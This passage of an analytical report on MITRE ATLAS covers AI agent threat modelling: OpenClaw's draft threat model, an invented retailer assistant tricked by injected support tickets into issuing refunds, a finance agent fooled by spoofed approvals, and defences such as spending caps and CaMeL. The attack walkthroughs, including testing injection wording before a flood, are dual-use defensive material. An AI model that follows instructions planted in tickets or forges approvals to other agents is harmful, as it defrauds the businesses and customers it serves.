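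This is a sensible way to read a set of attacks, but four is a small set. In MITRE's summaries, three of the attacks depend on a prompt but the one-click attack does not, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped it. The count also reflects what researchers chose to try on a fashionable product over ten days. MITRE uses it to identify "the most likely vulnerabilities", and Sundar's title refers to the "likeliest" techniques, but four exercises are too few to support either claim. They are good evidence of which steps work on OpenClaw, but only weak evidence of which ones criminals will choose.

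In its investigation, MITRE named mitigations for most techniques, such as restricting the agent's tools while it handles untrusted data. MITRE listed the mitigation for changes to the agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation", even though it had identified those changes as a chokepoint. The entries for malicious links and for escaping to the host computer have the same label.

MITRE says it found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but "unique" is probably too strong. The ATLAS entry for escaping to the host dates from 30 January 2026, in the middle of these events, but the technique has a counterpart in ATT&CK and could apply to any software that runs in a container.

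Under Impact, MITRE's mapping lists only the destruction of data through the agent's tools. Oddly, it omits External Harms, although the open panels exposed credentials for messaging accounts that an attacker could have used to write to the owner's friends. MITRE included data destruction because the agent needed no approval for it, and the agent needed no approval to send data out or use credentials either. The same reasoning supports listing External Harms, even though the researchers hurt nobody. A reader who planned from this table would prepare for lost files but might overlook harm to the owner's friends.

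### OpenClaw's own threat model

OpenClaw's community maintains a draft called *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. It divides the product by trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The five boundaries are the messaging channels, the separation between sessions, tool execution, content fetched from outside, and the supply of skills. The draft assigns each threat an identifier, an ATLAS tactic and an ATLAS technique.

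None of the three threats under Impact fits the technique listed for all three, Erode AI Model Integrity, which in MITRE's catalogue covers degrading a model's performance.

| Threat, as OpenClaw describes it | Closer ATLAS entry | Entry created |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker runs commands on the user's computer | Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent | March 2026 |
| An attacker uses up paid credits or computing power | Cost Harvesting | May 2021 |
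| An attacker makes the agent send harmful or offensive content | External Harms: Reputational Harm, or User Harm if the agent belongs to an individual | October 2023 |

The closest entry for the first threat may not have existed when the volunteers wrote the draft, but that doesn't explain their choices for the other two. A more likely explanation is that the form they were filling in asks for one technique per threat. Somebody looking for an Impact technique for an AI agent could easily choose the one with "AI Model" and "Integrity" in its name. The same habit appears elsewhere in the draft, which files attempts to get past the agent's approval checks under Craft Adversarial Data, a technique MITRE now lists only for predictive AI. The draft also includes a technique called Collection, which is the name of an ATLAS tactic. None of the nine techniques in its mapping comes from the agent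 entries that MITRE began adding in 2025.

The wrong label matters little for fixing the product, because OpenClaw's recommendations follow from the threats themselves: better approval prompts for commands, spending limits and a cap on messages per sender for the drained credits, and a filter on what the agent sends. All of these are reasonable, and none would have come from reading about eroded models. The label matters more to outsiders, because anyone who searched published threat models for External Harms would find nothing in OpenClaw's, although two of its three threats describe losses outside the system.

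The ranking of threats is a more serious problem. OpenClaw's risk matrix rates 13 threats by likelihood and impact. It includes running commands and draining credits but omits sending offensive content, the threat most plainly aimed at other people. The draft's three worked attack chains end with stolen credentials, commands run on the user's machine and data sent to the attacker, and none covers who is harmed next.

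OpenClaw's rules for vulnerability reports leave a similar gap. They exclude attacks that consist only of prompt injection and cross no trust boundary. This exclusion is reasonable, since every agent that reads web pages is open to some injection and the reports would never stop. But an agent that reads a hostile page and gives its owner a false account number may not have crossed a trust boundary, so the owner can lose $40,000 to an attack that the project does not count as a security flaw.

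### Two academic adaptations

Researchers have tried to make this work quicker and more specific to language models. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes a tool that drafts a threat model by having a language model search existing threat models and descriptions of an application's architecture. The tool is meant to reduce the need for security experts and to redo the threat model whenever the application changes, which would suit a catalogue that changes monthly. The early test used ChatGPT on one simple application, so it is too soon to say whether the tool would have caught OpenClaw's mislabelled threats or copied them.

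*InjectLab* (2025) uses the layout of ATT&CK to organize attacks made through prompts. It sorts more than 25 techniques under six tactics and supplies test prompts that a script can run, which makes it useful for checking whether a model follows hostile text. It covers little of what happens after the model follows the text, which depends on the model's tools and permissions.

### A retailer's support assistant

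An invented example shows what a fuller analysis would involve. A retailer's assistant runs whenever a customer submits a support ticket. It reads the ticket, looks up orders, replies from the company's real support address and issues refunds without asking anyone. If a customer's card has expired, the assistant can send the refund as store credit to the email address on the ticket. The refund tool rejects anything over $200 but leaves every other decision to the assistant. For larger claims, the assistant writes a summary and an employee decides.

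It is best to identify the losses first and then look for labels, since OpenClaw's draft seems to have gone wrong by fitting threats to labels too early. The table lists what the assistant has that an attacker might want.

| What the assistant has | What an attacker could do with it | Who loses | Sub-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource: metered access to a model | Get long answers to unrelated questions | The retailer | Financial Harm, if using the model this way counts as theft |
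| Authority: refunds | Claim credit for orders that never existed | The retailer | Financial Harm |
| Authority: order records | Obtain another customer's address and purchases | That customer | User Harm |
| Authority and trust: the support email address | Send customers a link to a fake payment page | Customers who pay, and the retailer if the story spreads | Financial Harm, User Harm, Reputational Harm |
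| Trust: summaries for staff | Have a bad claim described as checked and genuine | The retailer | Financial Harm |

Societal Harm does not apply here unless the shop sells mainly to children. AI Intellectual Property Theft does not apply either, because the retailer rents its model and has no training data worth stealing.

The last row is easy to miss. The refund tool's $200 limit applies only to the assistant's own actions. An employee who believes a false summary can still approve a $1,500 refund for a laptop that nobody returned.

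### One attack, step by step

The refund fraud would go through the ATLAS tactics roughly as follows.

1. **Discovery.** The attacker writes to support about a damaged kettle and asks what can be done. The replies reveal that the assistant can issue refunds and that it passes claims above $200 to a person. The technique is Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions.
2. **AI Attack Staging.** The attacker sends a few tickets with different hidden instructions until one of them produces a small credit. ATLAS calls this Verify Attack.
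3. **Initial Access.** The attacker submits the working text through the public support form, which is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.
4. **Execution.** The ticket's arrival starts the assistant, and the model follows the instructions in it. This is LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered.
5. **Privilege Escalation.** The assistant calls the refund tool, which the attacker has no right to use. This is AI Agent Tool Invocation.
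6. **Impact.** Store credit worth $200 arrives in the attacker's inbox, and the attacker sells it. This is External Harms: Financial Harm.

Step 4 requires judgement, because a customer who writes to a support assistant is arguably using the model directly. Triggered injection, which MITRE added in autumn 2025, depends on an action or event in the victim's environment. It fits best here because the ticket's arrival activates the assistant. "Direct" would fit better if the attacker were typing into a live chat, and "indirect" would fit better if an employee had asked for a summary of the day's tickets. The retailer should apply one rule consistently, or it will record the same fraud under three different categories.

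The July 2026 release classifies hostile content retrieved by a legitimate tool as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. That technique applies here because the tool that fetches the ticket works as intended, whereas MITRE reserves AI Agent Tool Poisoning for tools that are themselves malicious or compromised. MITRE notes that tool data poisoning can also count as prompt infiltration when the content arrives through a public-facing application, so an analyst could reasonably list both.

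To detect the fraud early, the retailer can log the odd questions in step 1, the run of similar tickets in step 2 and every refund call in step 5.

### How much the retailer could lose

ATLAS gives the steps but no amounts. For the refunds, the sum is short:

loss = number of hostile tickets × share that work × refund per ticket

If all 1,000 tickets succeeded at $200 each, the retailer would lose $200,000, the maximum in this example. If only 3% succeeded, which was about the overall success rate in the large public competition on prompt injection, the loss would be $6,000. But the attacker in this example tested the wording first, in step 2. Proven texts succeeded at least 50% of the time in the competition's reruns against Claude and GPT models, and at that rate 1,000 tickets would bring in $100,000 or more. The testing takes an afternoon and could multiply the takings by sixteen.

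A $5,000 daily limit on the assistant's refunds changes the calculation because it allows only 25 refunds of $200 a day. The table excludes genuine refunds for now.

| Hostile tickets | Share that work | Daily limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in one day | All | None | $200,000 |
| 1,000 in one day | 3% | None | $6,000 |
| 1,000 in one day | All | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 in one day | 3% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
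| 25 a day for 40 days | All | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| 25 a day, until staff notice after three days | All | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The limit saves $195,000 if an attacker sends a flood of tickets and nearly all of them work, but only $1,000 if most of them fail. An attacker who sends 25 tickets a day still collects the full $200,000 if nobody looks at the refunds for 40 days. The limit caps the loss at $5,000 a day, so its value depends on how soon somebody checks.

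Genuine customers share the limit with the attacker. If they normally receive $3,000 a day in refunds, the attacker can take $2,000 on a day when the genuine claims come first. An attacker who sends 25 tickets just after midnight uses up the whole limit, and customers with genuine claims have to wait until the next day. The retailer's loss stays at $5,000, but its customers now bear some of the harm.

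The limit has no effect on the other rows of the first table. Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to email a fake payment page to 2,000 customers, and 1% of them pay $150 each. Those 20 customers lose $3,000 in total. None of that money passes through the refund tool or appears in the retailer's accounts, so a retailer that estimated its exposure from its accounts alone would record no loss from this attack. The retailer needs a separate estimate for each group of people who could lose money. For this attack, the estimate would use the number of emails the assistant can send instead of the number of refunds.

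Most of these inputs are guesses. The easiest for the retailer to measure is the share of hostile tickets that win a refund. The retailer can send such tickets to a test copy of the assistant and count the refunds. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's project with industry has begun writing scenarios for such tests, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code lets testers swap one model for another, so the retailer could check whether a cheaper model grants more fraudulent refunds. The code was not yet public in May 2026, but a release was planned.

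### Delegation between agents

The fraud in the retailer example involves a single agent. Suppose the retailer adds a finance agent that can pay up to $2,000 and takes requests from the support assistant. A hostile ticket causes the assistant to send the finance agent a request for a $1,900 refund, with the claim that a manager has approved it. The finance agent doesn't receive the ticket, so it treats this as a normal request from the assistant and pays.

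Cisco's 2025 review of security frameworks criticized ATLAS as weak on coordination between agents, and this case is an example. Prompt injection covers the attack on the support assistant, but for the finance agent an analyst has to use techniques written for other situations. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning is close if we treat the support assistant as a source of data, and so is the July 2026 sub-technique for a compromised tool that returns misleading content. Neither covers the finance agent's critical mistake of accepting the assistant's claim that a manager had agreed.

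MITRE has moved some way towards this. The Lateral Movement tactic, added in October 2025, covers attackers who spread through an organisation's AI systems, and MITRE notes that agents are attractive because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. In March 2026 it added Agentic Resource Consumption, which includes attacks that make an agent keep delegating tasks to itself until it stalls, but these attacks involve only one agent and aim to waste resources. A technique for passing off a request as approved when one agent hands it to another would fit the retailer's case much better. From it, the developer would know to make the finance agent check the approval with the system that stores them.

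### Autonomous orchestration

The other common criticism is that the catalogues have no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself. Guru and colleagues made this criticism of ATT&CK, where they found no identifier for orchestration, for decisions to change course during an attack, or for execution with no human involved. It needs checking against ATLAS before it is applied there.

ATLAS already had a related entry, Deploy AI Agent, created in January 2026. It covers attackers who launch an agent in the victim's environment and let it work out how to reach their goals, which MITRE says also means "a loss of control for the adversary". The entry fits the Amazon Q prompt well, but it fits GTG-1002, the espionage group in Anthropic's study, less well. That group seems to have run its agent on its own machine and sent it into other people's networks. It also kept some control, since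 a person directed the final download of the data.

Two of the AI techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026 cover prompt injection. They describe how to take over someone else's model, not how an attacker's own agent conducts a campaign.

It is debatable whether orchestration should be a technique. A technique belongs to one stage of an attack, and orchestration is how an attacker links the stages together. If MITRE gave it an identifier, analysts would attach the identifier to nearly every serious attack within a year or two, and it would no longer be useful for distinguishing them. Guru and colleagues reasonably answer that defenders can look for orchestration, and they are developing signals for long runs of steps without human input. Adding a field to each case study for how much of the attack an agent carried out, and against how many targets, would address both concerns.

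The retailer's example shows why such a field would be useful. A person who writes and revises hostile tickets by hand might manage 30 a day. An agent could write 1,000 a day, reading the replies and improving the wording as it went. Both attacks would have the same six steps and the same ATLAS labels. But if there were no daily limit and every ticket succeeded, the first would expose the retailer to a loss of $6,000 a day and the second to $200,000.

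## Which defences limit harm outside the system

MITRE's July 2026 release of ATLAS lists no mitigations for External Harms or for four of its five sub-techniques. The fifth, AI Intellectual Property Theft, has three: restricting access to stored models and data, encrypting them, and keeping models off devices that attackers could get hold of. A later monthly release may have added mitigations for the others.

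### Why the harm entries are empty

The likely reason is that nobody can block an outcome directly. A company prevents a fraudulent payment by stopping one of the steps that lead to it, and MITRE attaches its defences to those steps. The table shows the number of mitigations for several techniques in the July release.

| ATLAS technique | Tactic | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution and two others | 12 |
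| LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | 7 |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Impact | 6 |
| Cost Harvesting | Impact | 4 |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Impact | 3 |
| Financial, Reputational, Societal and User Harm | Impact | 0 |

Three of the techniques with mitigations are also under Impact, so coming last in an attack can't fully explain why other techniques have none. Those three describe actions, which a defender can block.

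The gap is still a problem for anyone who starts with a harm and looks for ways to prevent it. A finance manager worried that an assistant will give staff a false account number, for example, has to work out which techniques lead to that result and then look up the defences for each. The manager will find filters, logs and test attacks, but not the obvious precaution of phoning the supplier. MITRE recommends confirming sensitive requests through a known call-back number, but only in its advice on phishing with deepfakes. It links no defence to the manipulation of citations, which made the false answer in the Copilot exercise look genuine.

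D3FEND is no better as a starting point, because MITRE has defined no artifacts there for Societal Harm or for External Harms as a whole. Some useful precautions may never appear in it, because a note in D3FEND's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* puts user training outside the catalogue's scope. A finance clerk's habit of phoning suppliers, for example, is largely a matter of training.

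Two documents come closer to what the manager needs. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) explains how to choose security controls according to the risk that AI adds to a system, but it dates from April 2025, six months before MITRE's first mitigations written for agents. OpenClaw's draft threat model has a more convenient layout, despite its mislabelled threats, because each harmful result has its own entry with the current defences, the remaining risk and what to do next.

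### Keys, caps and logs

Attackers who want a victim's computing power usually need a credential, so the simplest defence is to make credentials expire. An application can request a key that works for an hour and replace it automatically. A thief who copies the key can then use it for at most an hour, which makes it worth much less to a reseller.

Stolen login tokens give some idea of how much expiry matters. A login token is data that keeps a user signed in without having to enter the password again. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined tokens that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Somebody released the collection on Telegram on 2 August 2026, and Okta counted how many tokens had not expired by that date.

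| Provider | Stolen tokens | Unexpired | Share unexpired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

Most of the Anthropic tokens had apparently expired before the release, but very few of the Google ones had. The comparison is rough, because the malware may have collected some tokens much earlier than others, and a provider can cancel a token before it expires. The figures for the three larger companies also include ordinary consumer accounts, so many of those tokens may be unrelated to AI.

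Giving keys a short expiry time helps only if they expire before somebody uses them. In the Stony Brook experiment, a one-day limit would have disabled the leaked OpenAI keys before anyone spent the balance, but no practical expiry time would have stopped the bot that tested an Amazon key within seconds. An attacker who controls the machine that requests new keys can also keep requesting them.

A spending cap limits the loss however the thief got in. Suppose a company normally spends $800 a day on a model and sets a hard limit of $2,000. A thief can then add at most $1,200 to its bill on a normal day, compared with the $100,000 or more in some of Google's cases. But the company's own application also stops when the thief reaches the limit. An alert avoids that problem but relies on someone reading it. At $100,000 a day, a thief runs up $50,000 if an alert arrives in the evening and the staff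 don't see it until they come in twelve hours later.

Attackers in Google's cases removed limits and switched off alerts, so the account that uses the model should not have permission to change its own limits. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation that covers cost ceilings and, for agents, limits on repeated steps, tool calls and spending on other services. MITRE notes that counting requests is not enough, because one request can set off many model calls. This is sensible expert advice, but MITRE cites no measurements of how much money such limits have saved.

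A cap also protects the account holder far more than anyone else. The remaining $1,200 would be a modest loss for the company, but at the Opus 4.5 output price it would pay for about 120,000 scam emails to strangers, at 400 tokens each.

Full logging may protect those strangers better. MITRE notes that it can deter attackers who want to stay hidden, and the LLMjacking case provides some direct support, since the resale software rejected Amazon keys whose owners had turned on full logging. The owner has to pay for storage and protect a record of everything users typed. Logging will not deter thieves who use other software or don't care who reads their prompts.

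### Limits on what the assistant can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. For agents, MITRE recommends, among other measures, that an agent acting for one employee have no permission the employee lacks, and that a tool shared by several agents take on the restrictions of whichever agent calls it. These rules would stop a junior employee's assistant from opening the payroll, but a hostile email could still make the assistant misuse the permissions the employee does have, which is the confused-deputy problem again.

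Removing tools the current task doesn't need goes further. The AgentDojo paper tested a filter that had the model choose its tools before it read any outside text, and then removed the others. The filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from more than half to under 8%, and the agent did its ordinary work about as well as before. The filter worked because many of the tasks only involved reading, while the attacks involved sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools that the task required were enough to carry out the attack.

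The retailer's assistant belongs with that 17%, because it can't issue refunds without a refund tool. The retailer can still restrict how the assistant uses the tool, as the refund limit does. Ordinary code could also check that the order exists, that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and that the money or credit goes to the account on the order rather than to an address in the ticket. Since this code runs after the model has made its decision, the wording of the ticket can't change the checks. They will inconvenience some honest customers, such as those who have changed their email address and now have to wait for an employee.

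MITRE recommends validating an agent's inputs and outputs outside the agent, but even that could have failed in the Postmark case, because the malicious tool added the extra recipient after the agent had chosen the right one. The company's mail system would have had to check recipients against a permitted list after the message left the tool.

### Asking a person first

A company can require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. MITRE acknowledges that approvals take time and suggests matching the amount of oversight to the consequences, with very little for minor repetitive tasks and several approvers for the most serious ones. If the retailer issues 300 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking all of them would take ten hours. Checking only the largest tenth would take one hour, but an attacker could keep every claim just small enough to avoid review.

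The approver also needs the right information. Cursor's confirmation box hid the part of the tool call that contained the stolen keys. Similarly, a manager who sees only the assistant's summary of a laptop claim is relying on an assistant that the attacker has manipulated. The approval screen should take the order, payment and return records directly from the retailer's systems.

MITRE's recommendation includes no figures on how often approvers catch fraudulent requests. The rate probably depends on how many harmless requests they see, because someone who has approved 200 genuine refunds that morning is unlikely to read the next one closely.

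### Restricting outbound connections

Limiting an agent to a short list of addresses makes it harder for an attacker to use it to send out stolen data. MITRE recommends running an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and rebuilding it from a clean copy before each run. CISA advises organisations to look for outgoing traffic that is unusual for a system. Its alert concerns attackers who bring their own AI agents, but the same check could reveal a hijacked assistant. Neither organisation gives measurements of how well these defences work.

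An attacker may also be able to use a permitted address, which is a known weakness of this defence. Bard sent a user's conversation through a domain that Google owned, and the SesameOp malware exchanged messages through OpenAI. An assistant that researches products on the open web can't be limited to a short list of permitted addresses. Blocking connections also doesn't stop a false account number from reaching an employee in an ordinary answer.

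### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Restricted permissions limit the damage after a prompt injection works. In many products, developers also try to stop injections from working by telling the model to treat outside text only as information, or by using a second model to look for hostile instructions. MITRE advises companies to use both together.

Published results for these defences are often too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly found attack success rates near zero. A filter may still be worth having because it stops people who copy old attacks and costs little to run. But a company shouldn't give an agent more permissions just because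 the filter did well against a fixed list of prompts.

A filter also needs updating as attackers learn. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof is a reason to budget for maintenance, but companies can't use it to estimate how much a particular update will reduce their losses.

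A more reliable approach is to design the application so that outside text can't determine its actions. The crudest way to do this is another MITRE mitigation, in which the application blocks automatic tool calls or asks the user to confirm them once untrusted data enters the model's input. This suits an office assistant that occasionally reads a web page, but it would make the retailer's assistant almost useless because every run begins with an untrusted ticket.

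Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed a less restrictive design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It separates the work as follows:

1. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps to take.
2. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts particular values, such as a date or an address. It has no tools.
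3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks a policy, for instance that a confidential file may go only to people who already have access to it.

A hostile email can still supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the program. Each value carries a record of what the application may do with it, an idea borrowed from the capabilities that Hardy preferred. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. Losing seven percentage points is reasonable for an agent that handles money, though perhaps not for one that suggests restaurants. The guarantees also depend on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write.

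The retailer could build a simpler version in which one model reads the ticket and fills in a form with an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code would then decide whether the order qualified for a refund. A customer could still falsely claim that a working kettle had arrived broken, but that fraud was possible before the shop had an assistant.

CaMeL does not prevent an attack that only changes what the assistant tells its user. If an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's emails and one email contains a false account number, the assistant can include that number in the summary without making a forbidden tool call.

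### Checking facts outside the assistant

To limit harm from false answers, the company has to control which sources the assistant may rely on. MITRE recommends filtering retrieved documents and comparing answers with trusted material. A check that accepted any retrieved document would have passed the account number in the Copilot exercise, because the number came from a document that Copilot had retrieved.

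Payment details should therefore come only from the company's approved supplier file. Better still, the application could look them up with ordinary code and insert them into the answer, so that the model never writes them. The assistant would be only slightly less useful, because few employees need it to find bank details in old emails. An attacker would then have to change the supplier file, and companies already have controls for that kind of fraud.

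The last defence is to confirm new details by phone, using a number that came from neither the assistant nor the suspicious message. In the earlier invented example, the criminal could expect about four payments. If phone calls caught nine out of ten of them, fewer than one would remain on average. The nine in ten is also invented, and MITRE offers no measured figure. The call takes little effort and works equally well against an ordinary fake invoice.

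It does not help the retailer's customers, who may receive a fake payment link from the real support address. They have no supplier file to consult, and a careful customer who checked the sender's address would find it genuine. The retailer has to protect them itself, for example by setting its mail system to reject any message from the assistant that links to another company's site.

### Who is responsible for the fix

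Several of these defences depend on the AI product's vendor, and vendors don't always accept responsibility for them. After Pillar reported the Rules File Backdoor, Cursor decided that the risk was the users' responsibility, according to MITRE. That position is defensible because a rules file exists to tell the assistant what to do, the user chose to install it, and Cursor can't know which instructions the user would have refused.

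Pillar found that a developer could read a whole poisoned file and see nothing wrong. These files also spread through public repositories, so one file could affect many projects. GitHub's warning about hidden text was a better response than Cursor's, because a single change helped everyone who viewed such a file on GitHub's site. The warning doesn't help a developer who gets the file somewhere else.

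The dispute over login tokens is closer. Kupchik (2025), in *AIKatz*, described how he and his colleagues at Lumia took tokens from the memory of desktop AI applications. MITRE records the vendors' replies:

| Vendor | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed the report as informational, because the attack is local |
| Microsoft | Said the attack does not cross a security boundary, so it does not qualify for a CVE (an entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities) |
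| OpenAI | Closed the report as informational and said it was up to Microsoft to fix the behaviour |

The vendors make the conventional argument that the attack works only on a computer the attacker has already broken into, and that an AI company can't secure a machine somebody else controls.

Kupchik accepts that the attack begins after a breach, calling it "post-breach exploitation", and focuses on what the attacker can then do with the user's conversations. MITRE adds that the attacker could plant instructions with lasting effects and edit the history to hide them. A company might clean the laptop and believe the incident is over while the stolen token still works elsewhere.

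Later evidence partly supports the researchers. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* extended the attack to Antigravity, Google's coding application, so the weakness probably reflects a common way of building such programs rather than one company's mistake. Okta's count confirms that criminals collect AI companies' login tokens in bulk. But those tokens came from browsers rather than the memory of desktop applications, so they don't show that anyone has used Lumia's method.

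Both sides can be right, because they were answering different questions. The vendors were deciding whether their software had broken a security promise, which it probably had not. The researchers were asking whether the vendors could reduce the damage. They could, because a provider can make tokens expire sooner or make each one work only on the computer that received it, and a user can do neither. Anyscale and its critics disagreed in much the same way over Ray's missing password. OpenAI's reply named Microsoft as the company that should act, but Microsoft had concluded that there was no vulnerability to fix, which left no one responsible for the problem.

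Microsoft left part of the defence against the Copilot bank-details attack to its customers. It said it was investigating and improving its systems, and also pointed to "a robust suite of protection that customers can use to address these risks". This is fair where customers have a real choice, such as which mailboxes Copilot may search, but less fair where the defence depends on how Microsoft's software combines an email with a question, which customers cannot change.

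The people most exposed to external harm had no part in these exchanges between vendors and researchers. When Cursor says "users", it means developers. A developer who installs a poisoned rules file may lose nothing, while the attacker's script runs in the browsers of people who visit the finished website. Those visitors did not choose the assistant, accept its terms or see the file, and they can't turn on a setting to protect themselves. A vendor that grades a report only by the risk to its own customers will tend to rate such an attack as minor.
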